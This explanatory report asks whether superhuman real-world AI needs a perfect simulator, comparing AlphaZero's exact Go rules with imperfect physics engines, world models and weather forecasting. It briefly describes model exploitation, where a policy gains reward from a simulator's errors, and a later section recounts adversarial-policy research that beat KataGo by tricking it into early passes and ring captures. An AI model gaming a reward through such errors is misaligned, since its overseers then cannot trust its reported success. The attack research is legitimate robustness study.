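# Does superhuman AI in the real world need a perfect physical simulator? What AlphaZero had and real-world learning lacks

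## The question and the terms it uses

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that the AI laboratory DeepMind announced in December 2017. It started from random moves and the rules, played millions of games against itself, and became stronger than any human at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board than the other. The rules are short and unambiguous, so a program can compute the correct next position after any legal move. AlphaZero did all its practice inside such a program.

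No one has a program like that for a kitchen or a road. This contrast has led to an argument about the future of AI. The simplest form of the argument is that AI that acts in the real world cannot become superhuman the way AlphaZero did, because Go had a perfect simulator and the world has none. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms at Berkeley, gave the core of this argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), saying that the famous game results all came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". Ivan Bratko, a computer scientist in Ljubljana, observed in the same year that simulated games gave AlphaZero more learning data than real-world problems typically offer.

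The premises are fairly safe. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) contrasts games that come with a perfect simulator with real-world problems whose workings are "often complex and unknown". *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) says of the physical case that "there are no perfect simulators". The difficulty is whether the conclusion follows from these premises, which depends on what the simulator is for, how strictly one takes the word "needed", and what counts as superhuman. Two people can disagree about the argument merely because they answer one of these questions differently.

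### States, actions and rewards

Two examples recur throughout this report. One is a Go position in the middle of a game. The other is a robot arm that stands over a table and has to lift a cup with its two-fingered gripper.

The *state* is everything about a situation that affects what happens next. In Go it consists of the stones on the board, whose turn it is, and some of the recent past, because the rules forbid certain repetitions. A Go player sees the whole state. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaZero's network the last eight positions and the colour to play. The state of the arm and cup includes much more, such as the angle and speed of every joint, where the cup stands, what it weighs, how slippery its glaze is, and how much tea is in it. The robot can't observe most of this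 directly. It gets an *observation*, which consists of camera images and readings from its own joints, and has to infer the rest of the state.

An *action* is something the agent (the program or robot that makes the choices) can do at a given moment. In Go there are at most 362 actions, one for each point on the board plus the option to pass. For a robot arm, an action is a list of motor commands, each of which can take any value within a range, and the controller sends a new list many times a second.

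The *reward* is a number that measures success. AlphaZero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of each game, and the rules determined which it was. No such rules exist for lifting the cup, so a person must decide what "lifted" means (say, upright and 20 centimetres above the table for two seconds), and an instrument must then measure it.

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, nowadays usually a neural network. AlphaZero's network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot's policy as one that takes in the current observation, and optionally an instruction such as "pick up the cup", and produces a short sequence of future actions. Running a policy produces a *rollout*, a sequence of states and actions such as one game of Go or one attempt to pick up the cup.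 Trying something else from an earlier state requires a *reset*, which is a return to that state. A Go program does this by copying the board. With a real robot, someone has to put the cup back, and it never ends up in exactly the same place.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to obtain more reward. Formally, the goal is the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In imitation, by contrast, the policy copies human demonstrations. A reinforcement learner isn't shown the right action, so it finds good actions by trying many bad ones. A robot arm breaks cups when it learns this way, whereas a program playing Go only uses some electricity.

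### Exact and approximate simulators

A *simulator* is a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and, usually, a reward. A *perfect simulator* always matches the real task's outcomes, or their probabilities if the task involves chance. A program that implements the rules of Go easily meets this standard because the rules completely define the game. A perfect simulator of the arm would have to return the true next position of the cup and the exact image that the camera would record.

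People build approximate simulators in two ways. They write an *engineered simulator* themselves from equations or rules. The common kind in robotics is a physics engine, which might treat the arm and the cup as rigid bodies and compute the forces where they touch. A *world model* is a neural network that learns from data to predict what follows an action. Hou and colleagues write it as a probability distribution, p(next H states | present state, next H actions, instruction), where H is the number of steps ahead. Some world models predict only a compressed internal description of the future. A *generative world model* predicts the observations themselves, usually as video, so the arm's model would show the gripper closing and the cup rising or slipping.

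The definition that Hou and colleagues use excludes many video generators because it requires the predicted future to change with the action. A convincing clip of a rising cup is of little use if the cup rises whether or not the gripper closes. Even a model that meets this requirement is an estimate. The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio told Quanta Magazine that an estimate learned from data falls far short of a truly perfect model, especially when the reality is complex. Experiments are needed to show how large the difference is in practice.

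The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator acts in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two gaps that people often confuse. The "reality gap" is the mismatch between the simulator and the real world, averaged over the states and actions that occur in the real world. The "performance gap" is specific to a policy and equals |J_sim − J_real|, where J is the policy's expected total reward. If the arm lifts 95 of 100 simulated cups and 70 of 100 real ones, its performance gap is 25 percentage points. From here on, "sim-to-real gap" means the performance gap.

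The two quantities do not always rise and fall together. Suppose the simulator sets the cup's friction a third too high. A policy that grips firmly may still lift the real cup, but one that grips as lightly as the simulated friction allows will drop it. Worse, a policy can gain reward from the simulator's errors instead of from doing the task, which is called *model exploitation*. If a badly computed contact force flings the simulated cup upward whenever a finger clips its rim, trial and error will tend to find that trick and keep it. The program of Go's rules has no such errors.

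### Four jobs for a simulator

The most familiar use of a simulator is to produce training experience. The policy acts in the simulator, collects rewards and improves. For robotics, Aljalbout and colleagues point out that modern simulators run thousands of robots in parallel, faster than real time, at a fraction of the cost of real trials and with no danger to anyone. When a world model generates the rollouts, the method is called *imagination training*. Either way, the policy can run without the simulator once training ends.

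In lookahead, the agent uses the simulator while choosing an action. Before each move, AlphaZero tries out possible continuations. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (Stein, 2018) explains that this is feasible because AlphaZero can compute exactly what the board will look like after each one. A robot arm could similarly simulate ten grasps and carry out the best. It would need a good estimate of the present state and a simulator fast enough to produce results before it has to act, neither of which is required when the simulator is used only for practice.

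A simulator can also score a finished policy. For example, engineers who have trained five versions of the arm's policy could use one to find the best without running each on a real table for a week. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, treats scoring as a separate use of the same technology. Its reference point is SIMPLER, a simulated test judged by how well its results agree with tests on real robots. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) makes the distinction sharper by listing four roles that world models already play in robot learning (generating data, forming part of the policy, serving as a place to practise or plan, and estimating long-run reward) and observing that none of them establishes whether a model can reliably judge if a policy would succeed. Scoring is in some ways less demanding than training. A simulator that marks every policy ten points too high still ranks them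 correctly, and a finished policy is no longer learning to exploit the simulator's errors. That protection weakens if engineers choose among thousands of policies by their simulated scores.

Games also need opponents. *Self-play* is training in which an agent's opponents or partners are copies of itself, including past versions (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it would not forget how to beat strategies it no longer used (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). In self-play, the learner supplies the opponent and the simulator supplies the game environment. Together they make up the entire task in Go, because the game consists only of the rules and the other player.

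The arm's task with the cup involves no opponent. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of AlphaZero-style search outside games, found that the meaning of self-play is less clear in single-player tasks, and that researchers use the term for several things, such as competing against one's own earlier score. If the task were to hand the cup to a person, there would be a second party, but a copy of the arm's policy is probably a poor substitute for a person.

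An AI system may use a simulator for only one of these jobs. The claim that AI "needs a perfect simulator" could therefore be true for lookahead but false for training, or the reverse.

### What "needed" could mean

On the strictest reading, a perfect simulator is logically necessary, meaning that no method could ever produce superhuman performance at any real-world task without one. A single clear counterexample would refute this claim.

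A more modest reading is that other routes exist, but they require so many real trials, so much equipment or so many years that hardly anyone can use them. If an attempt at the cup takes ten seconds, one arm working day and night makes 8,640 attempts a day and needs about 116 days for a million, assuming that nothing breaks and resetting the cup takes no time. A hundred arms would need little more than a day, but the hardware would cost a hundred times as much. Approximate simulators do not automatically avoid the problem, since someone has to make them accurate. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* makes this objection in its subtitle: "Accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data." One counterexample does little to refute this reading. The relevant evidence is how many trials and how much engineering each success took, and whether those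 figures are falling.

The remaining reading of the question is about breadth. Perhaps engineers can build a good enough simulator for one cup or one sport by measuring what matters there and ignoring the rest. They can't do this for open-ended work, because nobody knows in advance what will matter. Someone who holds this view can accept any number of robots that are each superhuman at one task, and still deny that they add up to a machine that can be useful in an unfamiliar kitchen.

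Forecasts of slow progress require the cost problem or the breadth problem to stay severe throughout the forecast period, but they do not require the logical reading.

### What counts as superhuman

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term and gives four things it might mean: better than the average person at a task, better than the average expert, better than any human, or better than all of humanity working together. The first is too weak for a comparison with AlphaZero, and a match against a champion can't establish the last. Here, *superhuman* means better than the best humans at a stated task under stated conditions.

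The conditions matter in that definition. An arm that lifts cups faster than any person, with eight cameras around the table and a cup it has handled a million times, has beaten people under those conditions and perhaps under no others. The measure also has to be stated. A game of Go has a winner, but *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points out that it is not always clear what "superhuman" would mean outside contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For the cup, one would have to choose among speed, breakages, spilled tea and the variety of cups, and an arm might do better than people on one measure and worse on another.

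Superhuman performance in this sense is narrow because it is defined for a particular task. A widely used scale, summarised in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), grades AI systems separately on depth and breadth. It rates AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as superhuman at Go and less than competent at everything else. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats depth and breadth separately, arguing that AI has surpassed people at several individual tasks and that AI systems are becoming more general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) sets out a broader goal of a system that can adapt until it exceeds humans at any task humans can do.

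A fair contest against the best people, under conditions fixed beforehand, can settle a narrow claim that an AI is superhuman. A broad claim requires tests on tasks that the builders did not choose or prepare for. A long list of separate successes is weak support for it if each one took a new simulator and two years of engineering. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* proposes measuring adaptation time instead of counting skills. For a robot arm, that would mean giving it unfamiliar objects, such as a teapot or a wet glass, and measuring how much practice it needs before it handles them better than a person does.

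## How AlphaZero used the exact rules of Go

AlphaZero's training method came, with small changes, from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017. The original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero started with a randomly initialized neural network and code that implemented the rules of Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its training cycle in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program plays games against itself, searching ahead before each move. Training then adjusts the network so that its output is closer to what the searches found and to who won. The adjusted network guides the searches in the next batch of games.

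### Searching ahead from one position

For a position s, the network returns (p, v) = f(s), where p is a list of move probabilities and v, a number between −1 and +1, estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. An untrained network's estimates are useless, and even a trained network can miss a capture that is five moves away.

AlphaGo Zero improves on these estimates with a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a branching record of possible continuations from the present position. For each move a in each position s that it has reached, the search stores the network's probability P, the number of visits so far N, and the average result of those visits Q. It then runs many simulations. Each one starts at the present position and walks down the tree, always taking the move with the largest value of

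Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(s,a))

where ΣN counts the visits to all moves from that position and c is a constant. Q favours moves that have turned out well. The other term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as the visits to a move accumulate.

Suppose that only three moves matter, that the search has made 16 visits so far, and that c is 1. Then √ΣN is 4, and the scores are:

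| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The network gives A a higher probability, but the next simulation goes to B. The rules program places the stone, removes anything it captures, and returns the new position. If the tree already contains that position, the search uses the same formula to choose the opponent's reply, and repeats this until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree. The network then supplies p and v for that position. If the game has ended, the search uses the exact score instead of v.

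The search then works back up the path, using the result to update every average along it. If the result is worth +0.5 to the player considering B, B's average becomes (5 × 0.20 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.25, and the next simulation goes to B again. A result of −0.7 would have lowered the average to 0.05 and sent the next simulation to C.

In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Suppose 300 of them visit move A, 1,200 visit B and 100 visit C. The search's probabilities, written π, are then 19%, 75% and 6%, whereas the network had given 50%, 30% and 20%. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picked each move at random in proportion to the visits, so that the games would differ. After that, it played the most visited move.

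### Why the loop improves itself

Each position from a finished game becomes a training example with two targets: the search probabilities π, and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. If the network had forecast v = 0.1 and the player lost, this term would be (−1 − 0.1)² = 1.21. The second term penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. In the example above, it is 1.13 for the network's original probabilities and would fall to 0.70 if they matched the search's. The last term discourages large parameters, which helps the network avoid memorising its examples.

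The search usually finds better moves than the network that guides it, because it averages evaluations of many positions further into the game. If a move loses a group of stones five moves later, the network may not detect this from the current position, but it probably will from later positions in which the stones are nearly surrounded. The network learns to imitate the search, so it can immediately recognise moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search then starts from better estimates and finds better moves.

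With five seconds of search per move, the fully trained AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, playing whichever move it rated most probable, had a rating of 3,055. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four. The network's rating was slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, and well below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero therefore still needed the rules program after training, because without lookahead during the game it would have lost most of its advantage over people.

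If the network and the search learned only from each other, they could settle on the same mistake. The final score guards against this because the rules determine z regardless of the network's prediction. To save time, AlphaGo Zero resigned training games that it estimated were lost, so the network's estimate replaced the final score in those games. DeepMind therefore had it play a tenth of the games to the end regardless, and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of the games it would have resigned were winnable.

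The loop could also produce a stronger player than training on human examples did. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on expert human games. That network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught player beat it within its first 24 hours of training.

### What the rules program supplied

DeepMind listed the knowledge of Go it had built into AlphaGo Zero, and nearly all of it was the rules. The rest was the shape of the board and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. AlphaZero stopped using symmetry and was still stronger than AlphaGo Zero, so it didn't need that knowledge. The program that implements the rules was much more important, and the algorithm uses it at several points.

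Exact next states matter at every step of every simulation. The network can be wrong about how good a position is, but the search never evaluates a position that legal moves could not have produced. (MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, used a learned model here instead of the rules.)

Exact scoring provides z at the end of each training game and the result of any simulation that reaches the end of a game. Under the rules that people use, the score is not well defined if play stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a version of the rules written so that a computer can score any position, but scored its matches under Chinese rules. So even AlphaGo Zero trained on a slightly different task from the one it was tested on, though the difference seldom affects a game between competent players.

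AlphaZero can also copy and reset a position with almost no computation. Each of the 1,600 simulations starts from the same position, and the search formula depends on this because it compares moves by how they turned out from there. Theorists have also proved that resets are useful in themselves.

The program's speed determines how much experience it can gather in a given time. Silver and colleagues report in their AlphaZero preprint that it searched about 16,000 positions a second in Go. Applying the rules probably takes a negligible part of that time, since in chess AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second while Stockfish, a conventional chess program that needs much less computation to evaluate a position, searched 60 million. Copies of the program can also run side by side without interfering with one another. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess,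 shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report using 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs (chips designed for neural networks) to generate games, and only 16 newer ones to train the network on them.

Self-play also gave AlphaZero an opponent that was always at its own level. The rules program made this possible by accepting moves for both colours from the same network, which also proposed the opponent's replies during the search. Even the first games, between two players moving at random, had a winner and a loser, so the network could learn from them. A beginner that always faced a champion would lose every game and get z = −1 whatever it did. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that when you make a small discovery, your opponent has made it too and immediately uses it against you.

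AlphaGo Zero also used its simulator to score trained policies. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with its latest network, with no loss of strength.

### The cost of the same practice on a real board

AlphaGo Zero's first full run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. At the end of the run, it beat that version 100–0 in games with two hours of thinking time per player. A longer run of 40 days and 29 million games, with a larger network, produced a version that won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

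After 13 days of training on Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The same method took nine hours to train for chess and 12 for shogi. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero played 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program.

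If AlphaGo Zero had needed a physical board and each game had lasted two hours, the 4.9 million games of its shorter training run would have taken 9.8 million hours, or about 1,100 years, on a single board. The 40-day run would have taken about 6,600 years. Finishing the shorter run in three days would have required about 136,000 boards in constant use.

Even this leaves out the searches. If a game lasts 200 moves, 4.9 million games contain nearly a billion moves, each preceded by 1,600 simulations, for a total of about 1.6 trillion simulations. Setting up one position from each simulation on a real board, at ten seconds per position, would take one person roughly half a million years. The computer also had to run searches in parallel. At 0.4 seconds per search, one machine running one search at a time would take about 12 years to get through a billion moves, so finishing in three days meant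 running about 1,500 searches at once.

These figures measure how much practice this algorithm used, not how much Go requires. A professional who played a thousand games a year for 20 years would have played 20,000, or 0.4% of AlphaGo Zero's total. The comparison is loose, because people also study, take lessons and read other players' games, but it suggests that a method that learned more from each game could manage with far fewer. AlphaGo Zero's designers had little reason to look for one, because they could generate games so easily.

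### Defeats in spite of the exact rules

A perfect simulator did not produce perfect play. The best evidence comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program first published in 2019. It learns by self-play, as AlphaZero did, and is far stronger than the best humans in normal games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo.

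Their method, victim-play, differs from self-play in that the attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When the attacker searches ahead, it takes the opponent's replies from KataGo's network instead of its own, so it plans against the way KataGo tends to play. A randomly initialised attacker would lose nearly every game to a strong KataGo, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions from KataGo's training history. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to a later version, and eventually to versions that searched more deeply.

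The first successful attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, a few stray enemy stones can prevent a player from scoring an area that any human would say they control. KataGo passed with such stones still on the board, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead. KataGo had trained under this scoring rule, so its losses weren't caused by an inaccurate simulator.

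Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a new attacker. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only a move before the capture. More search helped only partly. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, a clearly superhuman setting. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million simulations a move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

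The attacker loses to human amateurs, but its strategy is simple enough for a person to copy. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

In ordinary play, the human needs the head start. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favor, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours of basic time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing during his turns. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the handicap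 was necessary because people can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms. KataGo is superhuman against opponents who try to play well, even though a competent amateur who knows the trick can beat it.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This soon made KataGo almost immune to the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker more training against the improved network, and it recovered to a 47% win rate. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed later versions of this defence and tested two others. In one, they alternated nine rounds of training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods,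 with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work from the research institute FAR.AI, adds a result for KataGo's December 2023 network with deeper search. New ring attackers beat every defence at least some of the time:

| Defence | KataGo's simulations per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
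| Seeded positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help somewhat. A separate attacker, trained from an early starting point against the version of KataGo that the nine rounds produced, won 81% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations a move but only 4% at 4,096. The transformer result is harder to interpret, because that network was weaker than KataGo and needed about 32,768 simulations a move to reach the level of top humans. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem. The KataGo project released transformer networks in 2026, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, so this possibility now matters in practice.

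Millions of games under exact rules could leave such a gap because the learner practises only in the positions that its own games produce, even though the simulator returns the right outcome for any position and move. Playing against a copy of itself gave KataGo little incentive to build these rings. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently fell well short of that ideal. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way may discourage exploration.

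Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo kept failing after it had practised against many rings. It learned to handle the shapes it had met but lost to slightly different ones that a human would treat as the same problem. Tseng and colleagues also found a separate weakness involving the rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo gave away two stones as if it could then recapture one, but the rule made that recapture illegal. Its simulator had enforced the rule throughout training, and its network received an input marking the moves that the rule forbade.

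Training KataGo against any one fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that a faster way of generating varied attacks might eventually close the gap in KataGo's defenses. They also propose training against a population of different opponents, which would take more computation.

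## Why the physical world has no exact simulator

People didn't write the laws that govern a cup on a table, as they did the rules of Go. Physicists know these laws very well, but that isn't enough to compute the cup's true next position. Some obstacles would remain with any computer that anyone could build. Others are engineering problems that may shrink, and a few have little to do with physics.

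### States that nobody can fully measure

The parts of the starting state that a robot can't observe can change the outcome considerably. In *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, Ma and Rodriguez (2018) analysed recordings of a robot arm that pushed a block 15 centimetres across a flat surface 2,000 times, at the same speed and from the same side of the block. The block followed visibly different paths, which fell into separate clusters on some surfaces. Most of this variation, which looked random, disappeared once Ma and Rodriguez accounted for which way the block faced at the start. The friction depended on the direction of sliding, whereas the usual models assume it doesn't. On two of the four materials some scatter remained, probably because hundreds of pushes had worn them down.

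An engineer could add direction-dependent friction to a simulator, but someone would have to measure it for each table, and again as the table wore. Ma and Rodriguez call the variability "explainable but inevitable in practice".

### Errors that grow exponentially

A slightly wrong starting state doesn't always matter. When a gripper closes on a cup, its fingers can push the cup into line, so an error of a few millimetres shrinks. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially instead:

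δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(t/τ)

Here δ₀ is the error at the start and τ is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. If a prediction becomes useless once its error reaches Δ, it lasts for

t = τ · ln(Δ/δ₀)

Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely divides δ₀ by 1,000. Since ln 1,000 is about 6.9, this extends the forecast by only about seven periods of length τ, or about two weeks if τ were two days. Go has no errors of this kind because a stone is either on a point or not, so a program that starts from the correct position can still compute the exact position 200 moves later.

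The atmosphere may be even harder to predict than this formula implies. Small-scale disturbances grow faster than large weather systems, so the errors that remain after more precise starting measurements grow faster at first. Suppose that a tenfold improvement in measurement adds three days to a forecast, the next adds a day and a half, and each further one adds half as much as the last. Then the improvements can never add more than six days in total. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the faster growth of smaller errors the "real" butterfly effect. In the physics-based simulations it examined, the smallest starting errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) reports that the accuracy of physics-based global forecasts gradually decays after about two weeks.

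### The cost of exact physics

Even with a perfectly measured starting state, the exact calculation would be far too large. Atoms follow the laws of quantum mechanics, and a full quantum description of n particles that each have two possible states takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 30 particles that is about a billion numbers, which fit in the memory of a good laptop. For 50 it is about a million times as many, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A cup of tea contains roughly 10²⁵ molecules. Physicists can accurately calculate some systems that are too large for a full description because they have a special structure, and quantum computers may add to the list, but nobody can do the exact calculation for a cup of tea.

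Chemists who simulate large molecules usually leave out most of the quantum detail and treat atoms as balls that attract and repel one another according to fitted formulas. Chemical bonds vibrate so fast that the program can advance only about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time, so simulating one millisecond takes about a trillion steps. If each step took a thousandth of a second to compute, the whole simulation would take about 32 years. More computers can speed up each step, but the steps must still run in order because each starts from the result of the last.

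Robot simulators can advance a few milliseconds per step because they replace the behaviour of all those atoms with a handful of measured numbers, such as a single friction coefficient between the cup and the gripper's fingers.

### Contact, friction and soft materials

This simplification causes the most trouble where objects touch. A finger can push a cup but can't pull it, and it is either touching the cup or not. The equations of motion therefore change form whenever contact begins or ends (Abuelsamen, 2026, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*). If bodies are assumed to be perfectly rigid, the equations sometimes don't determine what happens. For a rod sliding on rough ground, some configurations have no consistent solution and others have more than one.

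Physics engines avoid this by relaxing the rules in different ways. MuJoCo lets bodies overlap slightly and separates them over several steps, while PhysX pushes them apart within one step. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) compared the common methods and found that some of their approximations can severely widen the reality gap.

Physics engines make measurable errors even in simple collisions. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared three engines with 550 recorded tosses of a ten-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. With each engine's friction, stiffness and damping tuned to fit the recordings, the average position error was 13.5% of the cube's width in Drake, 14.9% in Bullet and 25.1% in MuJoCo, and the average rotation error was between 16 and 22 degrees. The engines reproduced most tosses well, but sometimes the simulated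 cube slid where the real one bounced and landed on another face. The best-fitting friction coefficients were 0.10 in Drake, 0.36 in Bullet and 0.22 in MuJoCo, while the directly measured value was 0.18. The tuned values apparently compensated for other errors in the engines, so they might not carry over to a different task.

In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three current engines on a wider range of materials. They ran each real experiment 20 times and recorded it with motion-capture cameras. They also measured the objects' properties and entered them into the engines without further tuning. The table gives some of the engines' errors, divided by the typical difference between one real trial and the average of all the real trials. A value below 1 means the engine came closer to the average than a typical real trial did.

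| Experiment | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |
| Satin sagging under its own weight | 7.94 | 11.73 | 19.90 |
| Satin flung through the air | 128.26 | 8.54 | 9.25 |
| Soft foam twisted | 17.14 | 10.86 | 16.78 |

The figures for the sliding cube are low partly because the real cube slid quite differently from one trial to the next. The highest figures come from experiments in which the real trials agreed closely, which makes a moderate error look large. Still, no engine was accurate throughout, and the ranking changed from task to task.

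Some errors are plain software faults. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated test in which a policy put a can in a basket and let go. PhysX wrongly detected the can inside the basket's wall and pushed it out within one four-millisecond step, which sent it flying at 22 metres a second, and the test was recorded as a failure. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of this policy's 44 failures contained such a jolt. Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to a fixed threshold in the collision calculation. With a smaller threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before. Engineers can fix such faults if they notice them. The compromises in modelling contact are harder to remove, because more accurate methods tend to be slower or to break down more often.

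### People, and goals without a score

If the robot must hand the cup to someone, the simulator must include that person. No equation predicts when a person will reach out or what they will do if the arm pauses. Recordings of people help only partly, because people adapt to the machine in front of them. Data collected with a slow, cautious arm may be a poor guide to how they would react to a fast one. Markets and people's preferences raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Go doesn't have this problem because its rules limit what an opponent can do, and a move that wins against the best replies also wins against any others.

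A simulator that modelled physics and people perfectly would still need a way to score the result. Of the 113 studies of robot hands that Abuelsamen reviewed, 98 stated a criterion for success, and no two used the same one. One study of grasping required the hand to hold the object ten centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepted half a second. In a study of turning objects in the hand, the experimenters measured the error when the controller predicted that it had reached the goal, so the policy partly determined when its own trial ended. Each of these criteria can be programmed exactly, but none fully captures what people want from a robot that handles cups. For example, training a policy only to hold a cup up for half a second doesn't reward it for keeping the tea in.

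### Weather forecasting as a test case

Weather forecasting offers an unusually good comparison of engineered and learned simulators, because both are used daily and can be checked against the next day's weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a leading engineered simulator, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which computes the motion of the air from physical equations on a nine-kilometre grid. A learned forecaster is a neural network that takes in the state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later, then repeats this on its own output to forecast further ahead. It resembles a robot's world model, except that it doesn't take an agent's actions as input.

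Most learned weather models train on about 40 years of *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, so part of their accuracy comes from an engineered simulator. Some scientists expected them to need far more data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an older estimate of 10³⁰ years, which assumed that forecasting meant searching past weather for a day almost identical to the present one. A neural network can instead learn patterns that hold in many places and seasons.

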